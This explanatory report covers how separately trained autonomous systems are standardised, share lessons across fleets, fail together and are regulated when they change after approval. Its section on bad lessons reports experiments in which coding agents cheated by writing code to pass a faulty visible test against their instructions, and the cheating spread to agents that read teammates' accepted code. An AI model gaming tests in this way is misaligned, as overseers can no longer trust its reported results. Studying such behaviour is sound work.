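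Mariners have more time than pilots, so their regulations can leave more to judgement. Two ships four nautical miles apart, heading towards each other at 12 knots each, have ten minutes before they meet. The regulations require officers to act in good time, to follow the ordinary practice of seamen and to depart from the rules if that is the only way to avoid immediate danger. A ship that should hold its course may manoeuvre once it is apparent that the other is not giving way, and must do so when the other ship's action alone can no longer prevent a collision.

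Engineers usually apply these rules to an autonomous ship by expressing them as geometric conditions. The software measures the other ship's bearing and course, classifies the encounter as head-on, crossing or overtaking, and forbids or penalises manoeuvres that break the rule for that type of encounter. In reinforcement learning, the penalty becomes part of the reward.

Some boundaries in the rules are easy to program. For example, a ship is overtaking if it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other ship's beam, the line straight out from its side. The head-on rule is harder to program because it applies when the other ship is "ahead or nearly ahead", which one developer might program as 5 degrees and another as 10. The drafters partly dealt with this by telling officers to assume that a meeting is head-on if they are in any doubt.

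Such differences can be fatal even between experienced crews. In 1956 the liners *Andrea Doria* and *Stockholm* approached each other off Nantucket, with fog between them. Officers on the *Andrea Doria* expected to pass starboard to starboard and turned left to widen the gap. The *Stockholm*'s officer expected to pass port to port and turned right. Each turn made sense given what the crew expected, but the ships collided and 51 people died.

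The regulations call for changes of course large enough for the other ship to notice easily, because a turn is also a signal. A policy rewarded only for the final distance between ships may learn to stay clear by making a series of tiny turns, which also saves fuel. A human officer watching on radar might see no turn and make an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre. Developers therefore have to reward a policy for making its turns easy to notice as well as for staying clear.

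The rules also describe encounters between two ships, but in a busy strait a ship may have to hold its course for one neighbour and give way to another at the same moment. Human officers handle this by slowing down, calling on the radio or relying on local custom.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships that covers matters such as remote control and the duties of the master. The code leaves the collision rules in force, so an autonomous ship has to follow the same collision rules as the crewed ships around it. Under the timetable that the IMO's safety committee set in June 2025, the IMO was due to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026. After a period of gathering experience, it would adopt a mandatory code by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032.

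### Examining machines as people examine crews

Two airline pilots can fly together an hour after they first meet. Like autonomous systems that learn separately, they have learned different lessons, from different schools and different frightening experiences, and they hold different private theories of flying. Their airline gives them the same checklists and standard calls, and examiners test them regularly in a simulator, but nobody tries to make them think alike.

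Supporters of behavioural standards want to treat learned systems in the same way. Regulators or commanders would publish procedures for the situations that systems share, test each policy on them, and license the versions that pass. Policies could still differ outside those situations. For example, if no other aircraft is near, it doesn't matter to anyone else whether a drone climbs over a wall or flies around it.

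Jensen said that his Air Force unit treats the CCA software much like a student pilot, first checking whether it can stay in its assigned space and avoid other aircraft, then adding harder tasks. He also wants pilots to be able to ask the software after a flight why it acted as it did, though that capability is still in development. The comparison extends to what an organisation needs besides written rules. According to the National Academies' account of military interoperability, standards work only when combined with testing, certification, version control and training.

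**Rules leave gaps.** The Überlingen and *Andrea Doria* collisions are examples from aviation and shipping, two of the most heavily regulated activities in the world. People fill most gaps by talking, watching faces or guessing what a sensible colleague would do. The CNAS (2025) announcement of Wallin's report argues that autonomous systems cannot rely on such informal coordination and need shared protocols instead.

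One response is to set a default for unforeseen cases, like the instruction to treat a doubtful encounter as head-on. Drones might slow down and hold separate altitudes until one of them has passed. This works when waiting does little harm, but it helps little when two munitions are running out of battery, because waiting then has the same effect as deciding not to strike. Language models have recently succeeded at writing programs that coordinate with unfamiliar partners, which suggests that machines may learn to fill some gaps in the rules themselves, but so far the evidence comes from games.

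A system that passes a test may still fail in situations the test did not cover. A pilot's simulator check might contain twenty events, and passing all of them shows only that the pilot's failure rate is probably below about 15%. Examiners accept so small a sample because they know a great deal about people. Someone who handles an engine fire calmly will probably not mistake a bridge for open sky. Examiners cannot make the same kind of inference about a learned policy. The simulated taxis, for example, behaved identically on one shift but differently on a longer one.

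Machines can, however, be tested for much longer than pilots. A policy that follows the procedure in a million simulated encounters has a failure rate below about three in a million, at least for encounters like those in the simulator. The result applies to every copy of a frozen version, whereas each pilot has to pass separately. Examiners can keep part of the test secret so that suppliers cannot train on it, and can add conditions in which separately trained systems tend to diverge, such as fog, glare and broken sensors. They should also test each system with partners from other suppliers, since good results with partners trained from other random seeds may not carry over, as happened in the card game Hanabi.

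Designers can also reduce how much the examination has to prove. TCAS places no constraints on how a pilot flies until a collision is about half a minute away, when a fixed procedure takes over. A drone could carry a similar layer of simple, standard rules above its learned policy. This would have saved the drones in the valley, but it would not help the two munitions, because a drone that has classified a friendly vehicle as hostile will not apply the rule for friendly vehicles.

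**Early standards can lock in poor designs.** Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, contrasts on-demand interoperability with the Pentagon's habit of fixing standards and requirements at the start, when planners may be unable to predict which systems will have to fight together. As an alternative, he cites STITCHES, a tool that grew out of DARPA funding and connects systems with different data formats without a global standard. The slow replacement of TCAS software supports his concern about rigidity. Industry authors who declare a commercial interest argue the other side in War on the Rocks. They cite the USB connector, which spread partly because devices from many manufacturers could rely on it.

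The two positions mostly concern different layers, so they conflict less than they seem to. A translator such as STITCHES can convert one drone's message "turning left" into another's format, but it cannot decide which of them should turn. The drones need a prior agreement for that, though perhaps only a small one. Aviation engineers have since developed a successor to TCAS, ACAS X, whose instructions come from a table that a computer optimised over a vast number of simulated encounters. ACAS X still coordinates with older systems by exchanging the same kind of restriction. The designers could replace nearly all the decision logic because they kept the few rules that both aircraft depend on.

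Allies deliberately have different laws and rules for using force, and no technical standard will remove those differences. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* warns that a coalition may contain systems that would engage a target under one country's rules and hold fire under another's, and that adversaries will look for such differences. Allies could still agree that each drone must announce which rules it is following. A partner that knows a neighbouring drone will hold fire can plan around it, even if the partner's own government would have allowed the shot.

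## Passing lessons across a fleet, and the risk that every unit fails alike

A behavioural standard does not pass on what one drone has learned. In 2015 the U.S. Air Force asked whether lessons learned by one system would be passed to the others. An owner could copy Drone B's weight of 0.4 to Drone A, but A would then lose what it had learned on the coast. Combining lessons is harder. Engineers can pool the data, average the weights during training, merge finished policies, or train one policy to imitate many others.

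### Pooling data and retraining centrally

Each unit records its observations, actions and their outcomes, then uploads the recordings. The owner trains one policy on every unit's recordings, tests it and sends it to the whole fleet. According to Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), Elon Musk popularised the name "fleet learning" for this in 2016 press releases about Tesla's Autopilot.

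Pooling can reveal a condition that no single unit could discover. Suppose the toy policy gains a second input, *t*, which is 1 under trees and 0 elsewhere. A always sees 0 and B always sees 1, so neither can work out what difference trees make. Training on both drones' flights could produce this rule for climbing:

0.7*x* − 0.75*t* − 1 > 0

With this rule, a drone on the coast climbs when it has more than about 14 metres of clear air, as A did, and a drone under trees climbs only when it has more than 25 metres, as B did. Without the extra input, pooled training can produce only one threshold, which suits neither place.

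The largest recent test used 96 two-armed robots of the same model. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had them pack a phone, charger, cable, case and manual into a box, a task that took two to three minutes. The robots began with a policy trained on human demonstrations and corrections. After that, people only reset the table and marked each attempt as a success or failure. When a robot failed, the software searched the successful recordings for similar moments and trained on those more often. The lessons carried over to robots that had supplied no data. On two such robots, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% in 120 trials.

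The gain depended on fleet size. With 16 robots, success reached only 86.7%, and with eight it fell below the starting level on both this task and assembling a stool. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also meant more data. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 robots to improve a single policy for eight tasks, including making tea and restocking shelves, and reached an average success rate of 95%. Their robots also learned from occasional human interventions.

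Pooling a fleet's recordings needs a fast connection. A typical phone-packing recording took up 1.58 gigabytes, and the fleet completed about 24 attempts a minute, which comes to roughly 5 gigabits per second, or about 15 terabytes over the day's 9,834 attempts. Yu and colleagues had a dedicated 30-gigabit link to the data centre. Drones flying under radio jamming would have to bring their recordings home.

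A pooled policy can also perform poorly in uncommon conditions. If one drone in a hundred flies in forest, its flights make up about 1% of the training data, so a policy that fails on all of them has only a slightly higher average error. Success rates from two test robots would not show that the policy had become worse at one unusual site.

### Federated averaging

Some owners cannot or will not send their recordings anywhere. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed a solution for mobile phones, whose data is often private and too bulky to upload:

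1. A server sends the same weights to every unit.
2. Each unit trains for a while on its own data.
3. Each unit returns its new weights and the number of examples it used.
4. The server averages the weights, counting units with more data more heavily, and starts another round.

If unit *k* trained on *n*ₖ examples and ended with weight *w*ₖ, and all the units together used *n* examples, then

*w*(new) = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) · *w*ₖ

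Suppose A has made 300 flights and reached 0.7, while B has made 100 flights and reached 0.4. The average, weighted by flights, is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.625. Both drones now climb when they have more than 16 metres of clear air, although B had learned to wait for 25 metres. B will hit branches again until its next round of training, and then the server will average away most of what it relearns.

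McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer exchanges than a method that combines updates after every training step. Each exchange can still be large. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning* (Duan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports 7.24 gigabytes per round for π0.5, the robot model that picked up balls in Cowling's tests. A phone-packing robot records that much in under 20 minutes, so exchanging weights once a day would still send far less data than uploading the recordings. Training only a small set of added weights cut each round to 0.24 gigabytes and reached the same final score, though it took about 20 more rounds.

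Duan and colleagues compared federated averaging with pooled training. In simulation, eight sites each held data for five of 40 tasks. On real robot arms, two or three sites shared six cube-stacking tasks.

| Test | Pooled training | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 97.00% | 97.50% |
| SmolVLA, simulation | 90.00% | 75.25% |
| π0.5, real arms at two sites | 70.8% | 55.0% |
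| π0.5, real arms at three sites | 67.8% | 43.3% |

The federated scores in simulation are the best from several rounds, so they may be slightly too high. SmolVLA probably scored lower because it had been trained on about a hundredth as much robot data before the experiment. Each site had to change its weights a lot to learn its own tasks, and averaging eight very different sets of weights produced a poor policy.

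The gap on real arms probably comes from the hardware. All the arms were the same model, but their owners had calibrated them differently. The angles recorded for one wrist joint differed between two sites by about 102 degrees on average and did not overlap. The averaged policy usually reached for the correct cube but could not grip it firmly or stack it precisely. A drone fleet with slightly different sensors or repairs could lose fine control in the same way, and a simulator with identical drones would not show this problem.

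One remedy is to average only part of the network and let each site keep the rest. This raised SmolVLA's score from 75.25% to 85.75% when each site's policy performed that site's tasks. But the server held only the shared part, which scored 0% on its own. There would be no complete policy to install on a replacement drone, and the existing drones would all have different policies.

Averaging sometimes helps by discarding local lessons. When Duan and colleagues swapped the positions of objects in the simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded 43.25% of the time after federated training and 22.50% after pooled training. They suggest that each site had memorised its own layouts, and that averaging cancelled much of that memorisation.

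### Merging policies trained separately

Policy merging combines the units' weights after each unit has finished training. Simple averaging often fails because two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order.

Suppose two small networks each have two hidden units. In the first, unit 1 measures clear air (*x*), unit 2 measures branches (*t*), and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. In the second, the roles are reversed, and the output is unit 2 minus unit 1. Both networks calculate *x* − *t*. If an engineer averages them weight by weight, each hidden unit receives half of *x* plus half of *t*, and each output weight becomes (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

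The engineer must therefore renumber one network's hidden units to match the other's before averaging. This is easy with two units, but ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging*, search for a good order step by step. Their method averages all the policies into a reference, then reorders each policy's units so that a blend of the policy and the reference still reproduces the actions in that robot's own recordings. It then repeats both steps. Federated averaging needs this less, because every robot starts each round with the same weights and a hidden unit usually keeps the same role.

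The robots send only trained weights, which by the paper's estimate amount to megabytes a day instead of terabytes. The researchers merged the weights repeatedly during training to get one policy for 50 simulated tasks. Training on the pooled data gave the upper limit on performance.

Models trained separately from the same starting point do not always merge well. In *Train Together or Merge Later?*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate expert for each of 18 simulated kitchen tasks, all starting from the same robot model. Four methods of merging the experts produced policies that succeeded 17.0% of the time on average. Training had changed each expert's action interface, the part of the network that converts between physical movements and internal numbers. When the researchers kept this part fixed during training, the average rose to 52.8%. A fleet owner who wants to merge separately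 trained units therefore needs to decide before training what all the units will keep in common.

The researchers got still better results by merging only the experts that seemed relevant to the first camera image and the instruction. After extra practice, the experts averaged 76.2% success on their own tasks and selective merging averaged 74.1%, while a single policy trained on all the tasks together reached 60.7%. Some individual tasks changed more than the average. For example, success at moving around the kitchen fell from 68% to 62% and success at turning on the microwave rose from 82% to 90%, though with 50 attempts per task some of this is chance. An operator would also have to predict which experts the software will combine.

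Merging can protect old skills as well. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) reports that combining a robot policy's weights from before and after training on a new task helped it keep its general abilities.

### Distilling many policies into one

Averaging weights requires networks of the same shape. Distillation trains one network to imitate the actions of others, so in principle the networks can differ in shape. In 2019, Zacharias and colleagues called fleet learning across dissimilar systems an unsolved problem. Distillation could make it easier, but the systems would still need comparable observations and actions.

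Kerbel, Ayalew and Ivanco (2024), in *Shared Learning of Powertrain Control Policies for Vehicle Fleets*, tried distillation on simulated commercial vehicles that learned when to change gear and how much torque to apply. Each vehicle sends a coordinator its policy, a second network that estimates how good each action is, and a random sample of the situations it has met. The coordinator trains a group policy to choose what the individual policies would choose, giving more weight to those whose choices look better than the alternatives. It sends the group policy back, and each vehicle then trains to minimise

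*L*(vehicle) = *L*(own driving) + λ · *D*(group, own)

where *D* measures how far the vehicle's choices differ from the group's. A small λ preserves local skill and lets vehicles drift apart, while a large one keeps them alike.

With ten vehicles, fuel economy was 8.5% better than when each learned alone, and performance varied less between vehicles. In another test, five vehicles practised only in towns, five only in suburbs and five only on motorways. All of them then performed consistently on a route that combined the three, so each group had benefited from what the others learned on roads it had never driven. Average performance improved little beyond about seven vehicles. Each vehicle's two networks had roughly 135,000 weights each, or about a megabyte in total. All the results come from simulation.

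Imitating a group can go wrong when its members have different but equally good habits. The group policy describes torque with a bell curve, which has only one peak. If half a drone fleet passed masts on the left and half on the right, a bell curve fitted to both would peak in the middle, at the mast. The coordinator would have to choose a side before fitting the curve.

*Federated Subspace Guided Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation for Non-IID Multi-Robot Manipulation* (2026) combines distillation with federated learning. Each robot trains on its own demonstrations while keeping its policy close to a fixed copy of the server's, and sends back updates instead of recordings.

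### How bad lessons spread

The same channels can also spread mistakes. Yu and colleagues' robots imitate only attempts that a person has marked as successful. If that person keeps approving boxes with no cable inside, all 96 robots may learn to leave the cable out.

Software agents can pick up a bad lesson without retraining. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it, and an agent that passed it had usually cheated. The models' weights never changed, so cheating could spread only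 through what agents read.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file showing their teammates' earlier code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one of the experiments, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so these agents had learned a method rather than just copied text.

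Vaid then changed only the file's text about the cheat. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected code cheated anyway. Marking a lesson as wrong may not stop it from spreading if the fleet owner leaves it in the shared memory.

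The habit also carried over to new work. When agents started a second problem in the same conversation with an empty file, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours but not whether that code had passed. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of agents cheating after three rounds was 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

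Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a planted first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Some units in a mixed fleet may therefore resist a bad lesson, as happened with the misleading notes in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case outside this study, in which a cheat spread through a shared library. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strongly such cheats spread, because the agents affected may already have been looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid much of that problem by controlling what each agent saw. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. For a fleet, this means testing a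 lesson before other units can read it, since a later correction may only partly undo the damage.

### One hundred vehicles and one rare event

Successfully sharing lessons makes units more alike, which helps operators and partners predict them. It also means they may all make the same mistake. Suppose 100 vehicles face a rare event, such as a citywide power cut, and each has a 1% chance of failing. The average number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1, whether the vehicles fail independently or all together.

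| | Independent vehicles | Identical vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none fails | 36.6% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 1% |

The identical fleet gets through the event without a failure far more often. If each failure does the same harm, the two fleets are equally safe on average. But if a city can tow away ten stalled cars and not a hundred, the identical fleet is much more dangerous.

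Real fleets fall somewhere between these cases, because even identical vehicles see slightly different things. Let *p* be each vehicle's chance of failing, *N* the number of vehicles and ρ the correlation between any two vehicles' failures. The variance, which measures how widely the number of failures spreads around its average, is

*Np*(1 − *p*) · [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

With 100 vehicles and a 1% failure rate, the variance in the number of failures is about 1 when failures are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and 99 when they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). A correlation of only 0.1 raises the variance from about 1 to nearly 11, so in a large fleet even a small tendency to fail together makes the number of failures much more variable.

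An owner could install two different policies, each on half the vehicles. If their faults were independent, the chance of losing the whole fleet would fall from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance of losing exactly half would be about 2%. Operators would also have to learn two policies, and the vehicles would have to coordinate with each other. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how independent the faults are.

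### Shared faults in separate designs

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and the researchers ran each one on a million random inputs.

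Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as we would expect if the programs failed independently, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. Different students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem, including special cases in the geometry.

Learned policies from different suppliers may share even more faults, since suppliers often start with the same pretrained models and similar data. Language models from different companies, for example, often choose the same wrong answer. Buying from two suppliers therefore gives less protection than multiplying their failure rates suggests. A buyer can measure the overlap by running both policies on the same difficult cases and counting how often they fail together.

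In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan found that uniformity can also do harm without any sudden failure. In their model, two firms hire from the same group of candidates, and each can use a shared algorithm or its own, less accurate, human judgement. Each firm may do better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, but the two may hire worse people overall than if both had relied on human judgement. If both use the algorithm and it underrates an excellent candidate, both are likely to overlook that person, who would have had two chances with separate judges.

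The same reasoning applies beyond hiring, to drones that check one another's work. Suppose two drones search the same ground for survivors, and the best detector finds 90% of them. If both drones carry that detector and see the same view, the second finds nobody new. Replacing one detector with a different type that finds only 85% would raise the total to 98.5% (1 − 0.1 × 0.15) if their misses were independent. Knight and Leveson's result suggests the true figure would be lower, though still at least 90%. An owner who picks the most accurate detector for each drone separately would miss this gain.

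### Robotaxi fleets

In December 2023, two of Waymo's driverless taxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an odd angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted how it would move. A second human driver might well have avoided the pickup, but the second taxi had the same software and made the same error. Waymo updated its fleet over the following weeks and later filed a recall covering 444 vehicles.

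A central update can reach every vehicle in a fleet quickly, but engineers still have to find the right correction. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could lead them to drive past stopped school buses. The recall was a formal safety filing; Waymo had already sent new software to the whole fleet in November. But the school district in Austin, Texas, which had counted about 20 illegal passes since the start of the school year, reported more after the update.

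The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 caused a different kind of common failure. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service until the next day. Its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But they sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that answers were late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

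Any fleet that relies on remote help can be overwhelmed when many units need it at once. Robohub describes simulations in which ten helpers support 100 robots that work in independent environments. If each robot needs help 1% of the time, the helpers usually have about one request to handle at a time. In a power cut, all 100 robots may ask together, leaving 90 to wait. After a power cut one evening in San Francisco, Waymo gave every car information about power cuts so that it could cross dark junctions with less hesitation, which could also improve the behaviour of cars in other cities.

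Identical vehicles also make faults easier to discover. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 vehicle-days will appear about three times a day in a uniform fleet of 3,000 cars. If the owner split those cars evenly among 30 policies, each with its own equally frequent fault, each fault would appear only about once every ten days, and engineers would have 30 to correct. This advantage is greatest for faults that affect one car at a time. An event that affects the whole city at once may come without earlier warning, so the owner has to rehearse it in simulation and plan for enough people to answer the calls.

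## Freezing a system or approving its changes in advance

According to the fourth premise, freezing a system restores sameness but takes away adaptability. Testers can examine a frozen fleet's policy once for all its units, but the units keep using what they learned earlier while roads, diseases and enemies change. An adaptive fleet may suit current conditions better, but it is no longer the system that the testers examined, and its units may come to differ from one another.

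The price depends largely on how often the maker can update the fleet. Suppose a frozen policy loses *d* percentage points of accuracy each month as the world changes, and every update restores the loss. With an update every *T* months,

average loss = *d* · *T* / 2

If the policy loses one point a month, the average loss is 6 points with yearly updates and about 0.1 with weekly updates, though weekly updates would require operators to relearn the system 52 times a year. The formula does not describe sudden changes. If an enemy begins jamming, a drone that cannot cope with jamming will keep failing until its next update.

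Some regulators offer a middle course, in which the maker describes future changes, and the limits on them, before release. Once the regulator approves the description, the maker can carry out those changes without asking again.

### US military advice on learning in service

In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, argued for freezing. They recommended that the US military not yet pursue systems that change their own decision processes during operations. They considered the term "continuous learning" misleading, because a change can also make a system worse or have no effect. Testers would have to check continuously that each change was an improvement and that the system had kept its old abilities.

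They also doubted that one unit could gather enough experience to learn much. OpenAI's game-playing bots needed about 10,000 years of simulated play to reach a standard that a person reaches in about 10,000 hours, and a drone in the field collects experience only in real time.

Porter and colleagues instead recommended recording new situations in the field, checking the recordings, retraining centrally and sending a tested update to every unit. They warned that without these shared updates, each unit would have its own strengths and weaknesses. Learning from real experience has since become much more efficient. For example, Yu and colleagues' 96 robots improved greatly after fewer than 10,000 attempts at packing a box. But those robots pooled their recordings to train one policy, which is close to what Porter and colleagues recommended.

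For programmes that insisted on continuous learning anyway, Porter and colleagues proposed checks at three levels. Each military unit would regularly run simple tests of critical behaviours on its own machines. An expert at battalion level would run more detailed tests less often. From time to time, a formally tested upgrade would make all the machines consistent again. They also suggested measuring how quickly a developer can teach a system something new with a fixed amount of data, time and money, without damaging its old skills. A buyer could use the result to estimate how much freezing would cost.

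The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) is more open to learning in service, which it calls "dynamic learning". The guidebook is advisory and describes the problem as not yet widespread. Because such a system keeps changing, the guidebook treats test results as only a snapshot of the system's performance.

The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers might barely notice the change, but they would have to decide whether it was appropriate and how it would affect missions on other brown terrain, such as dirt roads. The guidebook also warns that a vehicle may forget its training for rare but important situations if its everyday missions never include them.

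The Department of Defense also lists risks of using systems that do not learn. An enemy may be able to exploit a static system's predictable responses, although the same predictability can help a drone's pilot. Slow or outdated testing could delay useful learning systems and make them more expensive. The guidebook recommends continuing to test after the military has accepted a system, and using runtime assurance, in which separate software keeps the system within set limits while it operates. It also advises developers to document acceptable ranges of behaviour before deployment.

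### What current rules allow

Civilian rules differ mainly in whether a system may change itself or only its maker may change it.

| Rule | Status | Change after approval |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) roadmap for AI safety | Published in 2024; not binding | Deals first with AI that has finished learning |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on machine learning, second issue | Published in March 2024; not binding | Covers only models frozen at approval |
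| UN Regulation No. 156 on vehicle software updates | In force since January 2021 | The maker may update cars through an approved process |
| EU AI Act, Articles 15(4) and 43(4) | In force since August 2024, but the duties for high-risk systems start later | A system may keep learning if its maker documented the changes in advance |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Safety functions may evolve within limits, after an outside assessment |
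| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on change plans | Current edition from August 2025; not binding | The maker may carry out changes that the FDA has authorised in advance |

**Aviation.** The FAA calls frozen systems "learned" AI and adaptive ones "learning" AI. This distinction lets the agency begin with learned AI, whose versions engineers can test one at a time. EASA similarly distinguishes offline learning, which ends before approval, from online learning, which continues in operation. Its guidance does not cover online learning. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

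*Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, names safety assurance as one of the field's two most urgent problems. It mainly considers single vehicles and excludes swarms, so it does not address how aircraft that learn separately would work together.

Under UN Regulation No. 156, a carmaker needs an approved system for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, it must work out whether the update affects anything that regulators have approved, and if so it may need a new approval. If an update fails partway, the car must return to its previous software or to a safe state. The rules also provide for an identification number that inspectors can read from the car to identify its approved software. This works well for updates from the maker, but if a car's software adjusted its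 own weights, the number could stay the same while the car's behaviour changed.

A UN working party endorsed a draft global regulation on automated driving in January 2026, and the full vehicle forum was due to vote on it in June. Under the draft, manufacturers must present a structured safety argument and monitor their vehicles in service. In the United States, which does not use this approval system, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and regulators can demand a recall if a defect appears.

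Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the law, whenever someone substantially modifies it. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the original assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be.

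Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence what it learns next. A hospital could create such a feedback loop by retraining its sepsis tool on records that the tool's own alerts had influenced.

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Act does not cover military systems, and most of its duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own laws.

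Makers of medical devices also have to follow the EU's separate device law. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that no EU instrument yet offers an equivalent of the FDA's change plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that a planned reform would add such plans to the device law. For now, the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead makers to sell devices with a static model. The reform would help only with changes that a maker can foresee, and foreseeing them is often difficult for a new kind of device.

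The EU's Machinery Regulation covers many industrial robots. If a machine relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" for a safety function, an independent body must assess that part. The control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. It must also record data on its safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether the term covers a policy that learned beforehand and is now frozen.

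A robot arm with a fixed movement space can still learn useful things, such as a quicker way to reach a shelf, but it is not allowed to swing past its safety fence. This limit protects people outside the fence, but it does not help a worker who needs to predict what a particular arm will do, because two arms could learn very different movements inside their fences.

### Changes to all devices and changes at one site

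The FDA has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. By June 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use AI or machine learning. Afdideh and colleagues report that makers generally lock such devices once they are on the market. According to *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* (2026), the American approach treats later change as a normal part of a device's life.

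A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks, separately and together. If the maker departs from an authorised plan, it will probably need a new authorisation.

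The guidance allows changes made by people or automatically by software. The plan can provide for one update a year or for continuous adaptation during use. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests that makers set clear boundaries on what the software can change.

A maker must also state whether each change will be global, meaning the same on every device, or local, meaning it can differ between hospitals or even between patients. For a local change, the maker has to explain which local conditions justify it. The FDA gives the hypothetical example of software that recommends ventilator settings. The maker retrains it to suit patients with a particular condition at different sites, and updates it only at those sites.

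This distinction matters for standardisation. A global change makes devices differ only while the update is spreading, but with local changes the maker intends them to differ, and the differences can last. A doctor who moves between two of the ventilator sites may get different advice for similar patients, much as doctors who move between hospitals with retrained sepsis tools have to learn new alert thresholds.

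The guidance partly addresses this through labelling. The label should describe the user's version, including any site-specific changes. The FDA also asks makers how users will see the version number when they look at the device's results.

FDA issued the current edition of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in August 2025. According to the US law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), it still allows both global and local changes, and both manual and automatic ones.

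Automatic updates also raise the question of who approves each result. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance sets no standards for using a language model to judge updates. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asked how to evaluate a machine that supervises another machine.

### One change plan carried out

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how IMVARIA developed a second version under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the first. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

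Version 1 of the software used only the scan. In the permitted change, version 2 adds a second network that also takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath). The software combines the outputs of the two networks.

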